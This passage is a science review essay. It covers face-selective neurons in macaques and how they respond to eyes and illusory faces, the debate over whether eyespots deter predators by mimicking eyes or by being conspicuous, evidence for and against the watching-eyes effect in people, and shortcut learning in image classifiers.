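Training a network to recognise faces doesn't necessarily produce these preferences. Raman and Hosoya tested such a network with the same kind of collage, and most of its face-selective units preferred contrasts that involved the forehead, the largest part of the collage.

Half of the monkeys' cells responded more to some collages than to a real face. This is the clearest evidence in face cells of a cue stronger than the real thing, although it concerns the cells' firing rather than the monkeys' behavior.

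In *A face feature space in the macaque temporal lobe*, Freiwald, Tsao and Livingstone (2009) used cartoon faces to test how brain cells respond to exaggerated features. They varied 19 properties, such as the distance between the eyes and the size of the irises. When a property affected a cell, the cell usually responded most strongly at one end of the range, even where the cartoon had impossible proportions. A third of the cells responded most to the largest irises.

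Many of these responses rose steadily from one extreme to the other, like the straight-line score in the imaginary face detector. But for most properties, some cells preferred one extreme and others preferred the opposite, which is more useful for telling faces apart than for finding them. Iris size was an exception, because the cells mostly preferred large irises, as expected if irises help signal that a face is present. Freiwald and colleagues compared these cartoons only with other cartoons, so the result doesn't show that a cartoon with large irises produces more firing than a real face.

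### A hat in place of a face

Face cells can also respond when no part of a face is visible. Arcaro, Ponce and Livingstone (2020), in *The neurons that mistook a hat for a face*, showed two macaques large photographs of natural scenes. They moved each photograph so that different parts of it fell within the small area of the visual field that the cells responded to.

Cells in the middle patch responded to faces that were behind objects or under masks, baskets and paper bags. These responses came about 30 to 40 milliseconds later than responses to visible faces. To find out whether the body caused them, Arcaro and colleagues edited some photographs so that the same object appeared twice, once above a body and once elsewhere. The cells responded more to the object above the body. Some also responded to the empty space above a body.

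A body increased the response only when the face above it was missing or unclear, for example when random noise filled the shape of a face. Arcaro and colleagues suggest that a visible face already produces the maximum response.

These cells respond only weakly to a body in the position where they would normally respond to a face. The body's position is the useful cue, because a face is likely to be directly above a body. This cue will produce an error if a hat rests on a headless mannequin.

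The experiment also limits the claim that the eye is dominant. When Arcaro and colleagues blacked out the eyes in some photographs, cells in both the posterior and middle patches still responded to the faces, but later. An eye seems to matter most for the fastest response. In the posterior patch, however, the extra responses to masked faces and to objects above bodies were too small to be statistically reliable, so the body may matter more at later stages.

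### Parts in the anterior patches

Neuroscientists have linked the anterior patches to recognising individuals, a task that might require cells to combine information from the whole face. In *Local features drive identity responses in macaque anterior face patches*, Waidmann, Koyano and colleagues (2022) tested this by cutting up photographs of ten monkeys and recombining the parts. One monkey's eyes could appear with another's mouth on a third monkey's body. The joins were smooth enough for the new faces to look natural.

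Waidmann and colleagues studied 208 face-selective cells in two anterior patches, and most responded mainly to one part, such as the eyes or mouth. One cell responded strongly to a particular monkey's eyes, regardless of the mouth, head or body shown with them. Changing the eyes accounted for about 38 percent of the variation in its firing, while changing the mouth accounted for only about 2 percent. Another cell responded only to pictures that contained one monkey's mouth. Some cells still responded to their preferred part when it made up as little as 0.3 percent of the picture.

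Cells that preferred the eyes were the most common type in one patch, but in the other patch most of the classified cells preferred the mouth or the outer face, depending on where the electrodes were. Responding to a single part of the face may therefore be more common among face cells than responding to an eye in particular.

Waidmann and colleagues found very little sign that changing the eyes altered the cells' response to the mouth, or vice versa, as it would have if the cells had needed a particular combination of the two. But the recombined faces all had their parts in the normal places, so this result doesn't show that the cells ignore how a face is arranged.

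### Illusory faces without the arrangement

An illusory face is a better test of arrangement, because its "eyes" are ordinary things such as holes in a belt. In *Face cells encode object parts more than facial configuration of illusory faces*, Sharma, Vinken and colleagues (2024) recorded from the middle and anterior patches of eight macaques. They showed the monkeys images of objects with illusory faces and matched objects without them, many of them from Wardle and colleagues' work. The face cells responded more to the illusory faces, but the difference was much smaller than for real faces.

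Sharma and colleagues then cut the pictures into quarters. They shuffled the quarters in some pictures and showed single quarters in others. For each version, they calculated the d′ between objects with illusory faces and the matched objects. The table gives these values as a percentage of the d′ for the intact pictures.

| Version of the picture | Middle patch | Anterior patch | People's face ratings |
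|---|---|---|---|
| Intact | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Shuffled quarters | 37% | 57% | 15% |
| Quarters with "eyes", shown singly | 75% | 78% | 16% |

For the cells, the last row of the table sums the responses to the separate quarters that contained "eyes". These quarters preserved most of the cells' preference but very little of people's reported impression of a face. On a scale from 0 to 10, people rated the intact illusory faces 7.23 on average and the shuffled ones 1.84. The table's figure for shuffled pictures comes from people who said they had never tried to mentally reassemble the pieces. To them, the shuffled pictures looked hardly more face-like than ordinary objects.

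Shuffling reduced the cells' preference more than showing the "eyes" alone did. It also reduced the same preference in nearby cells that weren't face-selective, so much of its effect probably has nothing to do with faces. The larger reduction therefore doesn't show that the cells need a face-like arrangement, since shuffling also moves the parts and creates a new arrangement that could interfere with the response.

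Sharma and colleagues also used responses to ordinary objects to predict how much each site would prefer illusory faces. The predictions correlated with the measured preferences at 0.71 in the middle patch and 0.76 in the anterior patch. The cells may therefore respond to general features, such as small round shapes, that are common in faces and in objects with illusory faces.

The cells' responses may also differ from people's ratings because the cells were in monkeys. Monkeys look longer at objects with illusory faces, but they also like to look at small round things, so nobody knows whether they see the illusion. Sharma and colleagues chose the pictures for the test with single quarters partly because those pictures had already produced strong responses in the monkeys' cells. This could have made the influence of the "eyes" look larger than it usually is.

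### Evidence for whole-face processing

People do use the arrangement of a face's features. They recognise a nose or mouth more easily as part of a whole face than by itself, and they are much worse at recognising faces upside down. In the Thatcher illusion, the eyes and mouth are upside down in an otherwise normal photograph. The face looks grotesque when upright, but people hardly notice the change when the photograph is inverted. Sharma and colleagues cite evidence that macaques also notice such changes mainly in upright faces, and that face cells respond less when the eyes in an upright face are upside down.

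Freiwald and colleagues found both kinds of processing in the middle patch. They showed 33 cells all 128 combinations of seven cartoon parts, including hair, irises and mouth. The separate effects of the parts explained 52 percent of the variation in firing on average, and interactions between pairs explained another 18 percent. The cells did more than detect eyes, but they did not need a complete face to respond. They responded more strongly to changes in a feature when it was part of a whole, upright face.

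The timing of the recordings may explain some of the disagreement. Issa and DiCarlo focused on the first 40 milliseconds of the response, while Freiwald and colleagues included later activity. In *Rapid concerted switching of the neural code in the inferotemporal cortex*, Shi, Bi and colleagues (2026) found that face cells change what they respond to during this later period.

Shi and colleagues showed macaques more than 1,000 faces and 1,392 other objects. They used an image classifier to describe each picture as a list of features, then calculated which changes in those features made each cell fire more. At first, the changes that made a picture more face-like increased firing for both faces and objects. About 100 milliseconds after a face appeared, this preference reversed in 62 percent of the cells they analysed in one monkey's middle patch. The cells also began to respond to finer differences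 between faces. With enough cells, Shi and colleagues could identify individual faces more accurately from the later activity.

This switch did not happen for ordinary objects, and it was weaker for illusory faces than for human or monkey faces. Animal bodies without visible faces sometimes made the cells fire more than real faces did, but did not trigger the switch. Some damaged pictures of faces triggered it even though they produced little firing. The amount of firing therefore doesn't reliably indicate whether these cells process a picture as a face.

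A monkey's brain could use a simple cue to detect a possible face quickly and then examine it in more detail. Shi and colleagues' results fit this idea, but they don't show that the detailed stage requires a whole face. An eye in an outline might also be enough to trigger the switch to that stage.

### Eyes and the human brain

The best-known face-selective region in people is the fusiform face area, on the underside of the brain. Issa and DiCarlo cite an fMRI experiment by Tong and colleagues (2000) in which eyes alone produced a weaker signal there than a face without eyes. Eyes therefore don't dominate the response in this region, but they can still produce some preference for faces, since *Self-supervised learning yields representational signatures of category-selective cortex* found that the area responded more to eyes alone than to objects.

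This doesn't necessarily contradict the findings in monkeys. An fMRI signal combines activity over several seconds, so it could hide a brief early response to an eye. The monkey's posterior patch may also correspond better to the occipital face area, an earlier stage in the human brain. Issa and DiCarlo cite studies in which one eye alone produced early electrical and magnetic responses that seem to come from that area. These included the N170, which Paras and Webster's dark spots did not produce, so a real eye may have some feature that a pair of spots lacks.

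People also seem to rely on the eyes to detect faces quickly. In experiments that Issa and DiCarlo cite, people took longer to detect a face when its eyes were covered, but not when another part was covered.

### Switching off a face patch

A cell may respond to faces without helping to detect them. In *A causal relationship between face-patch activity and face-detection behavior*, Sadagopan, Zarco and Freiwald (2017) tested whether the middle patch plays a part in detection. They trained two macaques to find a target among 24 objects on a touchscreen. The target was a human face, a monkey's body or a shoe, and ranged from faint to easy to see. The researchers then injected muscimol, a drug that temporarily silences brain cells, into the middle patch on one side of the brain.

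Over 11 sessions, the drug reduced the monkeys' success at finding faces by about 11 percent. They needed a face to have a visibility of 0.45 on a scale from 0 to 1, up from 0.37, to find it half the time. The drug did not cause a statistically reliable drop in their success at finding bodies or shoes. Performance recovered after the drug wore off, and injections into nearby tissue had no reliable effect on finding faces.

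The effect was modest, but the monkeys still had the other face patches, including the middle patch on the opposite side, and the injection covered less than half of the target patch on average. The loss shrank over repeated sessions, perhaps because the monkeys learned to rely on the unaffected side or on other cues.

The experiment is strong evidence that the middle patch helps monkeys detect faces. It doesn't show that the patch does this by responding to eyes or to contrast, because every target face was intact. Repeating the test with faces whose eyes are covered or whose contrast is reversed could show whether silencing the patch affects detection less when those cues are missing.

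## Eyespots on wings and pictures of watching eyes

A single eye can make a monkey's face cells fire, but a response in the brain doesn't necessarily change what an animal does. Birds clearly avoid some butterflies with eye-like markings, but biologists have long disagreed about which feature of the markings puts them off. Psychologists have also long disagreed about whether pictures of eyes on a wall change people's behaviour at all.

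### Three explanations of eyespots

An *eyespot* is a marking of concentric rings that looks to people like an eye, usually with a dark centre and a lighter outer ring. Many butterflies and moths have eyespots, and so do some caterpillars, fish, frogs and birds. Biologists have proposed three main ways in which these markings could protect an animal:

- According to the *eye-mimicry hypothesis*, a predator mistakes the spots for the eyes of its own enemy. A small bird that is about to eat a moth sees what looks like an owl and retreats.
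- According to the *conspicuousness hypothesis*, predators hesitate to attack anything vivid or unfamiliar. The spots work because they stand out, and their likeness to eyes is a coincidence.
- According to the *deflection hypothesis*, the spots attract an attack instead of preventing it. The predator strikes at the edge of a wing, and the butterfly escapes with its body unharmed.

| Hypothesis | Shape | Pairing | Size |
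|---|---|---|---|
| Eye mimicry | Eye-like spots should deter more than other shapes | Two spots should deter more than one or many | Large enough to pass for an enemy's eye |
| Conspicuousness | Shape should not matter if the contrast and area are equal | Number should not matter if the total area is equal | Larger patterns should deter more |
| Deflection | Any shape that draws the strike | Not needed | Small, and far from the body |

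Deflection is the least controversial of the three. Prudic, Stoehr and colleagues (2015), in *Eyespots deflect predator attack increasing fitness*, tested it with praying mantids and the butterfly *Bicyclus anynana*, which has large, bright eyespots in the wet season and small, dull ones in the dry season. The mantids found the wet-season butterflies more easily, but they struck at the eyespots more often and had more difficulty catching these butterflies, and more of them survived. A mantid might strike at an eyespot because it looks like an eye or because it stands out, so the result doesn't favour either of the other hypotheses.

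The main dispute is whether large eyespots, which seem to stop birds from attacking in the first place, work because they look like eyes or because they are conspicuous. The two explanations are hard to separate because real eyes are conspicuous too, so an experimenter who makes a spot less like an eye will often make it less noticeable as well.

### Great tits and chickens

De Bona, Valkonen and colleagues (2015), in *Bluff or Bias*, dealt with this problem by keeping the contrast the same. They showed great tits animated pictures of butterflies and owls on a computer screen. Some butterflies had natural-looking eyespots, some had none, and some had altered spots with the same contrast that looked less like eyes. Some owls had eyes and others did not. The natural-looking eyespots deterred the tits as much as the owls' eyes did, and more than the altered spots did.

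This result favours mimicry, because a bird that responded only to contrast should have treated both kinds of spot alike. It doesn't rule out conspicuousness, since two patterns with the same contrast can differ in how easily a bird notices them. Computer screens also leave out ultraviolet light, which most birds can see.

The experiment in *What makes eyespots intimidating* (Mukherjee and Kodandaramaiah, 2015) fits neither hypothesis well. It gave 603 young chickens a choice between two paper butterflies, each with a piece of corn on it, and recorded which one each bird attacked first.

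Given two butterflies, the chickens avoided the one with a pair of eyespots when the other had none. Ten small eyespots with the same total area as the pair gave no detectable protection. A pair also worked better than one large eyespot of equal area. These results suggest that having two eyespots matters, as expected if they mimic eyes. Halving the area of each eyespot made no difference, although it should have if eyespots work by being conspicuous.

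But the chicks were just as wary of paired fan shapes as of paired round eyespots, which is evidence against the idea that eyespots work by mimicking eyes. Mukherjee and Kodandaramaiah had cut the fans out of the eyespots, so the two patterns may have looked too similar for the chicks to tell apart, especially as many pecked less than a second after seeing the food. The chicks may have been using a coarse cue, such as two strong marks side by side. People use a similar cue when they see a face in a wall socket.

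The chickens had grown up on a farm and had never met a predator, so they can't have learned what an owl looks like. Their avoidance therefore seems to be innate.

### Combining 33 studies

A *meta-analysis* combines the results of separate studies into one estimate, usually giving more weight to more precise results. *A systematic review and meta-analysis of eyespot anti-predator mechanisms* (Mizuno, Lagisz and colleagues, 2024) combined 270 results from 33 studies of birds. The researchers measured how much more the birds avoided prey with a pattern than prey without one, for example by attacking less or later.

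Eyespots increased avoidance by 24 percent on average, and other conspicuous patterns increased it by 17 percent. This difference could easily be due to chance. Larger patterns increased avoidance more. Mizuno and colleagues concluded that the evidence supports conspicuousness more than mimicry, because mimicry should have produced a clear difference between eyespots and other patterns.

However, the lack of a detected difference does not show that the two kinds of pattern work equally well. The published figures are compatible with avoidance being anywhere from about 14 percent lower to about 31 percent higher with eyespots than with other patterns, so the analysis could easily have missed a real advantage for eyespots. The increase for the other patterns was also not statistically reliable on its own.

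Another problem is that 71 percent of the results for "other patterns" came from circles. If birds treat a plain circle as an eye, as people did with the dark spots in Paras and Webster's random patterns, the analysis partly compared good imitations of eyes with poor ones.

Larger marks could deter birds by being more conspicuous or by suggesting a larger enemy, so the effect of size isn't clear evidence for conspicuousness. The number of marks doesn't settle the question either. Single marks seemed to deter birds more than groups did, but the trend was no longer statistically reliable once Mizuno and colleagues accounted for the patterns' area. They also point out that a bird often sees only one of a predator's eyes, so a mimic may not need two.

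De Bona and colleagues' experiment is not among the 33 studies. Mizuno and colleagues left out experiments that showed birds the eyes of real predators, because they wanted to study the markings on butterflies and caterpillars. This rule is reasonable, but it excluded some of the best evidence for mimicry from the average.

The journal *eLife* published two reviewers' comments on Mizuno and colleagues' work. One found the conclusions compelling and had no objection to the analysis, but thought firm conclusions would need more experiments. The other was not convinced, because the studies ranged from paper triangles to real wings and from one species of bird indoors to unknown birds outdoors, and because most of the support for conspicuousness came from a single research group. This reviewer also argued that researchers can measure size and contrast but have to judge for themselves how much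 a pattern resembles an eye, and that some of the changes they made to the patterns may have been too slight to matter to a bird.

Mizuno and colleagues replied that they do not reject mimicry and that both hypotheses could be correct. About 80 percent of the variation in their data was between results from the same study, so changing the details of the prey or the pattern can matter a great deal, even when the researchers and methods stay the same. An average does not show these differences.

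In a later field experiment, *Eyespot peek‐a‐boo*, Postema (2024) put out clay models of a caterpillar that has eyespots and hides in rolled leaves. Among the 659 models in the main analysis, eyespots made no difference to how often birds attacked models on open leaves. Inside leaf rolls, birds attacked only 3.5 percent of the models with eyespots, about 7 percentage points fewer than of those without. A bird that opens a leaf roll sees the eyespots suddenly and at close range, which might make them more frightening. Averaging the two situations would hide this difference and suggest a modest benefit in both.

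### Asking a machine whether a moth looks like an owl

Researchers have recently tried using image classifiers instead of human judgment to assess resemblance. Skojec, Godfrey and colleagues (2026), in *Eyespots in Automeris Moths Mimic Sympatric Owl Species*, trained small neural networks to tell photographs of owls' faces from photographs of *Automeris* moths, which reveal large eyespots on their hindwings when disturbed. The most complex networks labelled 60 percent of the moths as owls. When the researchers used a moth without eyespots instead, the networks' median accuracy was 87.5 percent. The *Automeris* moths also tended to look slightly more like owls from the same areas.

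Skojec and colleagues conclude that the eyespots probably mimic owls' eyes. The link with geography is interesting because conspicuousness alone gives no reason to expect it, but the correlation is weak (0.22). The networks' mistakes are harder to interpret. A coin toss would mislabel half of the moths, so a network that mislabels 60 percent has failed to learn the task or become biased towards answering "owl".

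The comparison moth is also not ideal. It has no eyespots, so its wings are both less eye-like and less conspicuous than those of *Automeris*. A moth with bold stripes would have been a better comparison. Most importantly, the study tested no birds, and a network and a bird may use different cues even when they make the same mistake.

### Eyes painted on cattle

In *Artificial eyespots on cattle reduce predation by large carnivores*, Radford, McNutt and colleagues (2020) tested eyespots on much larger prey. They worked with 14 herds near the Okavango Delta in Botswana, where lions and leopards kill cattle that graze unguarded. They painted a large eye on each side of the rump of some cattle and crosses of a similar size on others. They handled the remaining cattle in the same way but did not paint them. The paint lasted about 24 days, so they tried to renew it roughly every four weeks.

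Over four years, lions killed 18 of the cattle and a leopard killed one. Radford and colleagues added the crosses only in 2017, so the fairest comparison uses the last two years.

| Marking | Cattle, 2015–2018 | Killed | Cattle, 2017–2018 | Killed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eyes | 683 | 0 | 560 | 0 |
| Crosses | 543 | 4 | 543 | 4 |
| None | 835 | 15 | 608 | 8 |

Besides looking like eyes, the painted eyes added strong contrast, the smell of paint and something a lion had never seen before. Any of these could have explained the result if the researchers had compared the eyes only with bare rumps. The cross-marked cattle helped rule out these explanations because crosses share all three features but don't look like eyes.

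Radford and colleagues' statistical analysis, which accounted for the herd and the time since painting, found that eyes worked better than crosses and crosses worked better than no paint. The simple counts from 2017 and 2018 strongly support only the advantage of eyes over no paint. If eyes had no effect, there would be about a 0.5 percent chance that all eight deaths among the eye-painted and unmarked cattle would be in the unmarked group. If eyes and crosses were equally effective, there would be about a 6 percent chance that all four deaths among the eye-painted and cross-marked cattle would be in the cross-marked group. If crosses had no effect, there would still be about a one in four chance that unmarked cattle would fare at least this much worse than cross-marked cattle.

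The eyes and crosses differed in colour as well as shape. Many of the eyes combined black with white or yellow, while each cross was only one colour. The eyes may therefore have been more conspicuous, and Radford and colleagues recommend two-coloured crosses for future trials.

Even if the lions responded to the painted eyes as eyes, they probably did not take them for the eyes of an enemy, because they were too large and too far apart to resemble those of any animal that lions fear. Radford and colleagues prefer the *detection hypothesis*, under which a lion depends on surprise and gives up when its prey seems to be looking at it. On this hypothesis, the lion uses the painted eye as a proxy for an alert cow, whereas under eye mimicry a bird uses an eyespot as a proxy for an owl.

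Satellite-tracking collars showed that the three groups wandered similar distances from home and spent similar numbers of nights outside, so the eye-marked cattle were not simply safer to begin with. But from 2017 on, only about a third of each herd had eyes painted on them. A lion that avoided an eye-marked animal could still kill its neighbour, so the trial doesn't show that painting a whole herd would reduce total deaths.

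### Do pictures of eyes make people generous?

People usually behave better when someone is watching, because others may reward or punish them for what they do. The *watching-eyes effect* is the claim that a picture of eyes can have a similar influence. The target category here is a real observer, and the picture provides one cue to an observer when none is present.

Much of the evidence comes from the Dictator Game, in which one player receives some money and decides how much to give to a stranger, who has no say. In 2005 Haley and Fessler had 124 people play the game, some of them with eye-like images in view. The images were not very realistic, and the players knew their decisions were anonymous. Nettle, Harper and colleagues (2013) point out in *The watching eyes effect in the Dictator Game* that the experiment found two separate effects. Players who saw eyes gave more on average, and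 they were more likely to give something instead of nothing.

Nettle and colleagues repeated the experiment with 118 students, who each received £5. Posters on the laboratory walls showed either a pair of eyes or the university's logo. Of the students who saw the eyes, 80 percent gave something, compared with 63 percent of those who saw the logo, but the average gift was no higher. Fewer of them gave more than half (9 percent, compared with 22 percent), so the eyes seemed to make extreme choices less common in both directions.

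Nettle and colleagues then combined the seven Dictator Game studies available at the time, which had 887 participants. Eyes did not reliably increase the average gift, but they multiplied the odds of giving something by 1.39. If 63 percent of people give something without the eyes, about 70 percent would give something with them. Nettle and colleagues suggested that the eyes make people behave more alike instead of making them more generous.

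### The coffee room and other field experiments

Bateson, Nettle and Roberts ran the best-known field experiment, published in 2006, in a university coffee room where people were supposed to pay for their drinks through an honesty box. They put up photocopied pictures of eyes at some times and flowers at others. Nettle, in *Breaking cover on the watching eyes effect*, recalls that contributions rose substantially when the eyes were on the wall.

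Bateson, Nettle and their students followed this with experiments on everyday behaviour. They and other researchers reported that pictures of eyes reduced littering and bicycle theft and increased charitable donations in a supermarket. Nettle also cites positive results from outside the group, including a study of donations in a Japanese tavern and a campaign by the charity Keep Britain Tidy against dog fouling.

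These experiments measured the real behaviour of people who did not know they were being studied, but they make it harder to identify what caused that behaviour. The bicycle study's title quotes a written warning, "Cycle thieves, we are watching you", and a thief might respond to the words as well as to the eyes. *Improving recycling sorting behaviour with human eye nudges* raises a related possibility, that eyes draw people's attention to nearby written instructions. In that case the picture could change behaviour without making anyone feel watched, and another picture that attracts attention might work just as well.

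### Larger analyses and failed replications

In 2017 Northover and colleagues published two meta-analyses that found no effect of pictures of watching eyes on generosity. The British Psychological Society reports that one measured the average amount people gave, in 26 experiments with 2,700 participants, and the effect size was 0.03. The other measured whether people gave anything, in 27 experiments with nearly 20,000 participants, and the effect size was 0.13.

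An effect of 0.03 means that eyes raise the average gift by 3 percent of a standard deviation, which would be about 4 pence out of £5 in Nettle and colleagues' game. One of the researchers nevertheless called their conclusions about the literature tentative in an article for SPSP, a society of personality and social psychologists.

Pictures of eyes might be better at discouraging bad behaviour than at encouraging good behaviour. *Do 'watching eyes' influence antisocial behavior?* (Dear, Dutton and Fox, 2019) combined 15 experiments and found that eyes reduced the risk of antisocial behaviour by 35 percent. For example, if 20 people in 100 would normally drop litter, about 13 would do so in front of a picture of eyes. This effect is much more useful than 4 pence, but the estimate comes from only 13 papers.

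In *No effect of ‘watching eyes’*, Rotella, Sparks and colleagues (2021) tried to replicate the effect on generosity with 355 students, using an analysis plan they had published in advance. Each student divided 10 Canadian dollars either anonymously with a plain computer screen, anonymously with stylised eyes on the screen, or knowing that the other participants would see the decision. The eyes did not reliably change how much the students gave or how closely watched they felt.

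The students who made their decisions in public did feel more closely watched, but they gave no more than the others either. This makes the pictured eyes' failure to increase giving less informative, because a picture of an observer could hardly increase giving when real observers didn't. One reason may be that more than half of the students gave away at least half of the money even when they were anonymous, which left little room for an increase.

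Two meta-analyses from 2024 covered a much wider range of behaviour, with 216 effect sizes from 91 articles. They found small but statistically reliable effects. The odds ratio for whether people did something, such as giving or littering, was about 1.26, enough to raise a rate of 63 percent to about 68 percent. The effect on how much they did was 0.117 standard deviations, or about 17 pence in Nettle and colleagues' game. The type of behaviour made no significant difference, which doesn't support the idea that eyes work mainly against bad behaviour.

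More recent experiments have not strengthened the case. Lv, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting the Watching-Eyes Effect in the Ultimatum Game*, used a game in which the second player can reject an offer, leaving both players with nothing. In two online studies with 260 and 256 participants, players who saw an Eye of Horus, an ancient Egyptian symbol, did not make more generous offers than players who saw a picture of a cloud. In the second study, 75 percent of the players who saw the eye offered an equal split, compared with 89 percent of those who saw the cloud. This difference is the opposite of the predicted effect, but it could be chance because the researchers tested several outcomes. Eyes were also unlikely to increase offers in this setting, because the players were anonymous and offered about half of the money on average anyway.

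Pictures of eyes may even make people less honest. PsyPost's *The unexpected consequence of watching eyes* describes a survey in China in which some people could finish sooner by giving a false blood type. Those who saw pictures of eyes were more likely to lie. One of the researchers suggested that people had found the eyes off-putting.

### Nettle's reply

Nettle argues that the failed replications don't contradict the coffee-room result, because they tested something else. The coffee-room experiment met four conditions:

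- People faced a real decision in everyday life.
- They did not know that they were taking part in an experiment.
- Few real people were around to watch them.
- Most people did not behave well without encouragement.

In a typical laboratory game, people know that an experimenter will study their choices, and many are generous from the start, so a picture of eyes adds little. According to Nettle, the 2017 work on generosity covered only such laboratory studies and left out the coffee-room experiment and the later field experiments modelled on it. He knows of no attempt to repeat the coffee-room experiment exactly.

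Rotella and colleagues' results fit this argument well, since their students gave generously in every situation. Nettle's conditions are also plausible, because a weak sign of an observer should matter most when there is no better evidence about who is watching.

Other evidence fits Nettle's argument less well. His argument suggests that field experiments should produce larger effects, but the 2024 meta-analyses found no significant difference between types of experiment. This does not settle the matter, because a field experiment can still break one of his conditions, for example by taking place in a crowd. There are also negative results from the field, such as the 2018 paper by Koornneef and colleagues, *Surveillance cues do not enhance altruistic behavior among anonymous strangers in the field*.

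Nettle's reply shows that the coffee-room result could be real, but it adds no new evidence that it is. It also makes the claim much narrower. An effect that appears only when people are alone, unaware of any study and inclined to behave badly might still be useful beside an honesty box, but it would not support the broader idea that people automatically respond to any pair of eyes as if someone were there.

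### What would settle the two disputes

For eyespots, Mizuno and colleagues propose two sets of experiments. One would keep the marks the same size and vary their number, from the few that butterflies normally have to far more than any butterfly has. The other would keep number and size the same and vary the shape. The shapes should include some without circles, and researchers should use a model of bird vision, including ultraviolet, to check that all are equally easy to see.

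Researchers could test the effect of novelty separately by letting birds become equally familiar with eye-like and other patterns before comparing how strongly they avoid each. If birds avoid the patterns only because they are unfamiliar, both kinds should lose their effect at about the same rate. If birds still avoid the eye-like patterns more, mimicry would be the better explanation.

Two-coloured crosses would be a fairer comparison for the eyes painted on cattle. Hyenas could help to test the detection hypothesis because they chase their prey instead of ambushing it, so being seen should matter much less to them than to lions. If painted eyes deterred lions but not hyenas, this would suggest that lions treat the eyes as a sign that the prey has noticed them. Radford and colleagues recorded only three kills by hyenas, one in each group, which is far too few to tell.

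Settling the watching-eyes dispute mainly requires repeating the coffee-room experiment in many places, following a published plan, with eyes in some weeks and other pictures in others, in random order. The other pictures should attract as much attention as the eyes, and some rooms should have no written instructions near the pictures. In some weeks a real person should sit within sight of the payment box. If people paid more in front of a real person but not in front of the eyes, a picture of eyes would not be enough to make them pay more. If they paid no more in either case, the experiment would have tested the wrong behaviour.

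## Shortcut learning in machine vision

An image classifier learns its cues from training pictures, whereas fish and birds inherit many of theirs. Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020), in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, define a shortcut as a decision rule that does well on standard tests but fails under more demanding conditions, such as everyday use. One of their examples is a program that detected pneumonia in X-rays from several hospitals but did much worse on X-rays from new ones. It had learned to recognise the hospital, for instance from a metal token in the scan. Because pneumonia was more common at some hospitals than others, recognising the hospital was enough to make fairly good predictions.

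### Nested sets of rules

A decision rule is any way of getting from a picture to an answer. Geirhos and colleagues arrange these rules in nested sets, each contained in the one before:

- all possible rules, most of which don't work at all
- rules that give the right answers for the training pictures
- rules that also work on new pictures from the same source
- rules that also work when conditions change without changing the right answer, including the *intended solution*

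A model is *overfitting* when it learns a rule that works only on the training pictures, for example by memorising them. A shortcut also works on new pictures from the same source, but fails when conditions change. Ordinary tests can't detect shortcuts, because researchers usually choose the test pictures at random from the same collection as the training pictures, so both sets contain the same accidental patterns.

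Geirhos and colleagues demonstrated shortcut learning by training a small network to tell stars from moons. In the training pictures, the stars were always at the top right or bottom left and the moons at the top left or bottom right. The network did well on new pictures with the same layout. When the stars and moons appeared in other places, it did no better than guessing.

At least three rules fitted the training pictures. The network could have told stars from moons by their shape, their location, or the number of white pixels, since the moons were smaller. It learned to use location. Most people would use shape, but nothing in the training pictures showed that this was the intended rule.

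### What produces shortcuts

A model can learn a shortcut only if some cue correlates with the target category in the training data. Many of these cues occur naturally, like the grass around a cow. Collecting more pictures from the same source doesn't remove the correlation, because if 90 percent of a thousand cow photographs show grass, about 90 percent of a million will too.

The training objective doesn't favour the intended cue, because a rule based on location and a rule based on shape would both get a perfect score on the stars and moons. Training can also nearly stop once one cue works. In a simple classifier that outputs a probability p that the picture shows a star, each training step changes a cue's weight in proportion to

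(correct answer − p) × value of the cue

The correct answer for a star is 1, and p starts at about 0.5, so the first factor is about 0.5. Once location has raised p to 0.99, the factor is 0.01, and the training signal for shape is 50 times weaker. Animals show a similar effect called *blocking*. Once they have learned that a flash of light predicts food, they sometimes fail to learn that a second, equally reliable signal does too.

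Finally, the usual training procedures tend to find simple rules, which is known as *simplicity bias*. To identify a star by its location, a network can add up the brightness in the top right and bottom left quarters of the picture and subtract the brightness in the other two. A positive total means a star. Recognising a star's shape wherever it appears takes several layers of processing.

Counting white pixels is just as simple, so simplicity alone doesn't explain why the network used location. The strength of the signal may also matter. If a star covers 100 white pixels and a moon 80, the location totals are +100 and −80, a difference of 180, while the pixel counts differ by 20.

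The network's design also affects which rules are simple. A convolutional network applies the same filters everywhere in the picture. It could count white pixels, but Geirhos and colleagues point out that this design would prevent it from using location.

### How shortcuts differ from sign stimuli and ordinary errors

Evolution shapes an animal's response to a sign stimulus, whereas a network learns a shortcut from data, so new training pictures can remove the shortcut within one training run. Responding to a sign stimulus may serve an animal well all its life, but a rule counts as a shortcut only if it fails under some relevant change.

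Animals can learn shortcuts too. Geirhos and colleagues describe rats that seemed to find their way through a maze by distinguishing subtle colours, although rats have poor colour vision. The rats were smelling the paint, and their apparent ability to tell the colours apart disappeared when researchers controlled for smell.

A classifier can make mistakes without relying on a shortcut, for example when a photograph is too blurred for anyone to recognise the cow in it. A classifier that relies on grass to identify cows will also miss them in sharp photographs if they are standing on a beach. Its errors are concentrated in pictures where the cue (grass) and the target (a cow) don't occur together, so researchers can look for a shortcut by changing the cue and leaving the target alone.

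### Texture against shape

Much of the early evidence comes from networks trained on ImageNet, a collection of about 1.3 million photographs in 1,000 categories. *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture* (Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues, 2018) tested whether these networks recognise objects by shape or by texture. The test used 1,280 pictures from 16 categories, in which a program had given one object the surface of another, such as a cat with the skin of an elephant.

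People saw each picture for 0.3 seconds and then chose a category. When their answer matched either the shape or the texture, it matched the shape 95.9 percent of the time. The figure was 42.9 percent for the network AlexNet and between 17 and 31 percent for GoogLeNet, ResNet-50 and VGG-16.

Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025) questioned this comparison in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*. They point out that the texture covered the background as well as the object, which gave networks extra evidence for the texture. People also answered by clicking on icons of object outlines, which may have encouraged them to think about shape.

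Burgert and colleagues instead removed one cue at a time from ordinary photographs. The table shows how much of their original accuracy people and networks kept without each cue.

| Change to the photograph | People | ResNet-50, older training | ResNet-50, newer training | CLIP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Texture smoothed away | 98% | 80% | 87% | 95% |
| Cut into 9 tiles and shuffled | 97% | 83% | 94% | 96% |
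| Cut into 36 tiles and shuffled | 76% | 28% | 62% | 76% |

Burgert and colleagues concluded that the older networks relied mainly on small-scale shape, such as the contours of an object's parts. But their changes to the images removed more shape than texture. By their own measures, this kind of smoothing leaves about half of the texture, while shuffling 36 tiles leaves less than a fifth of the shape. The older network might have lost more accuracy if they had removed more of the texture.

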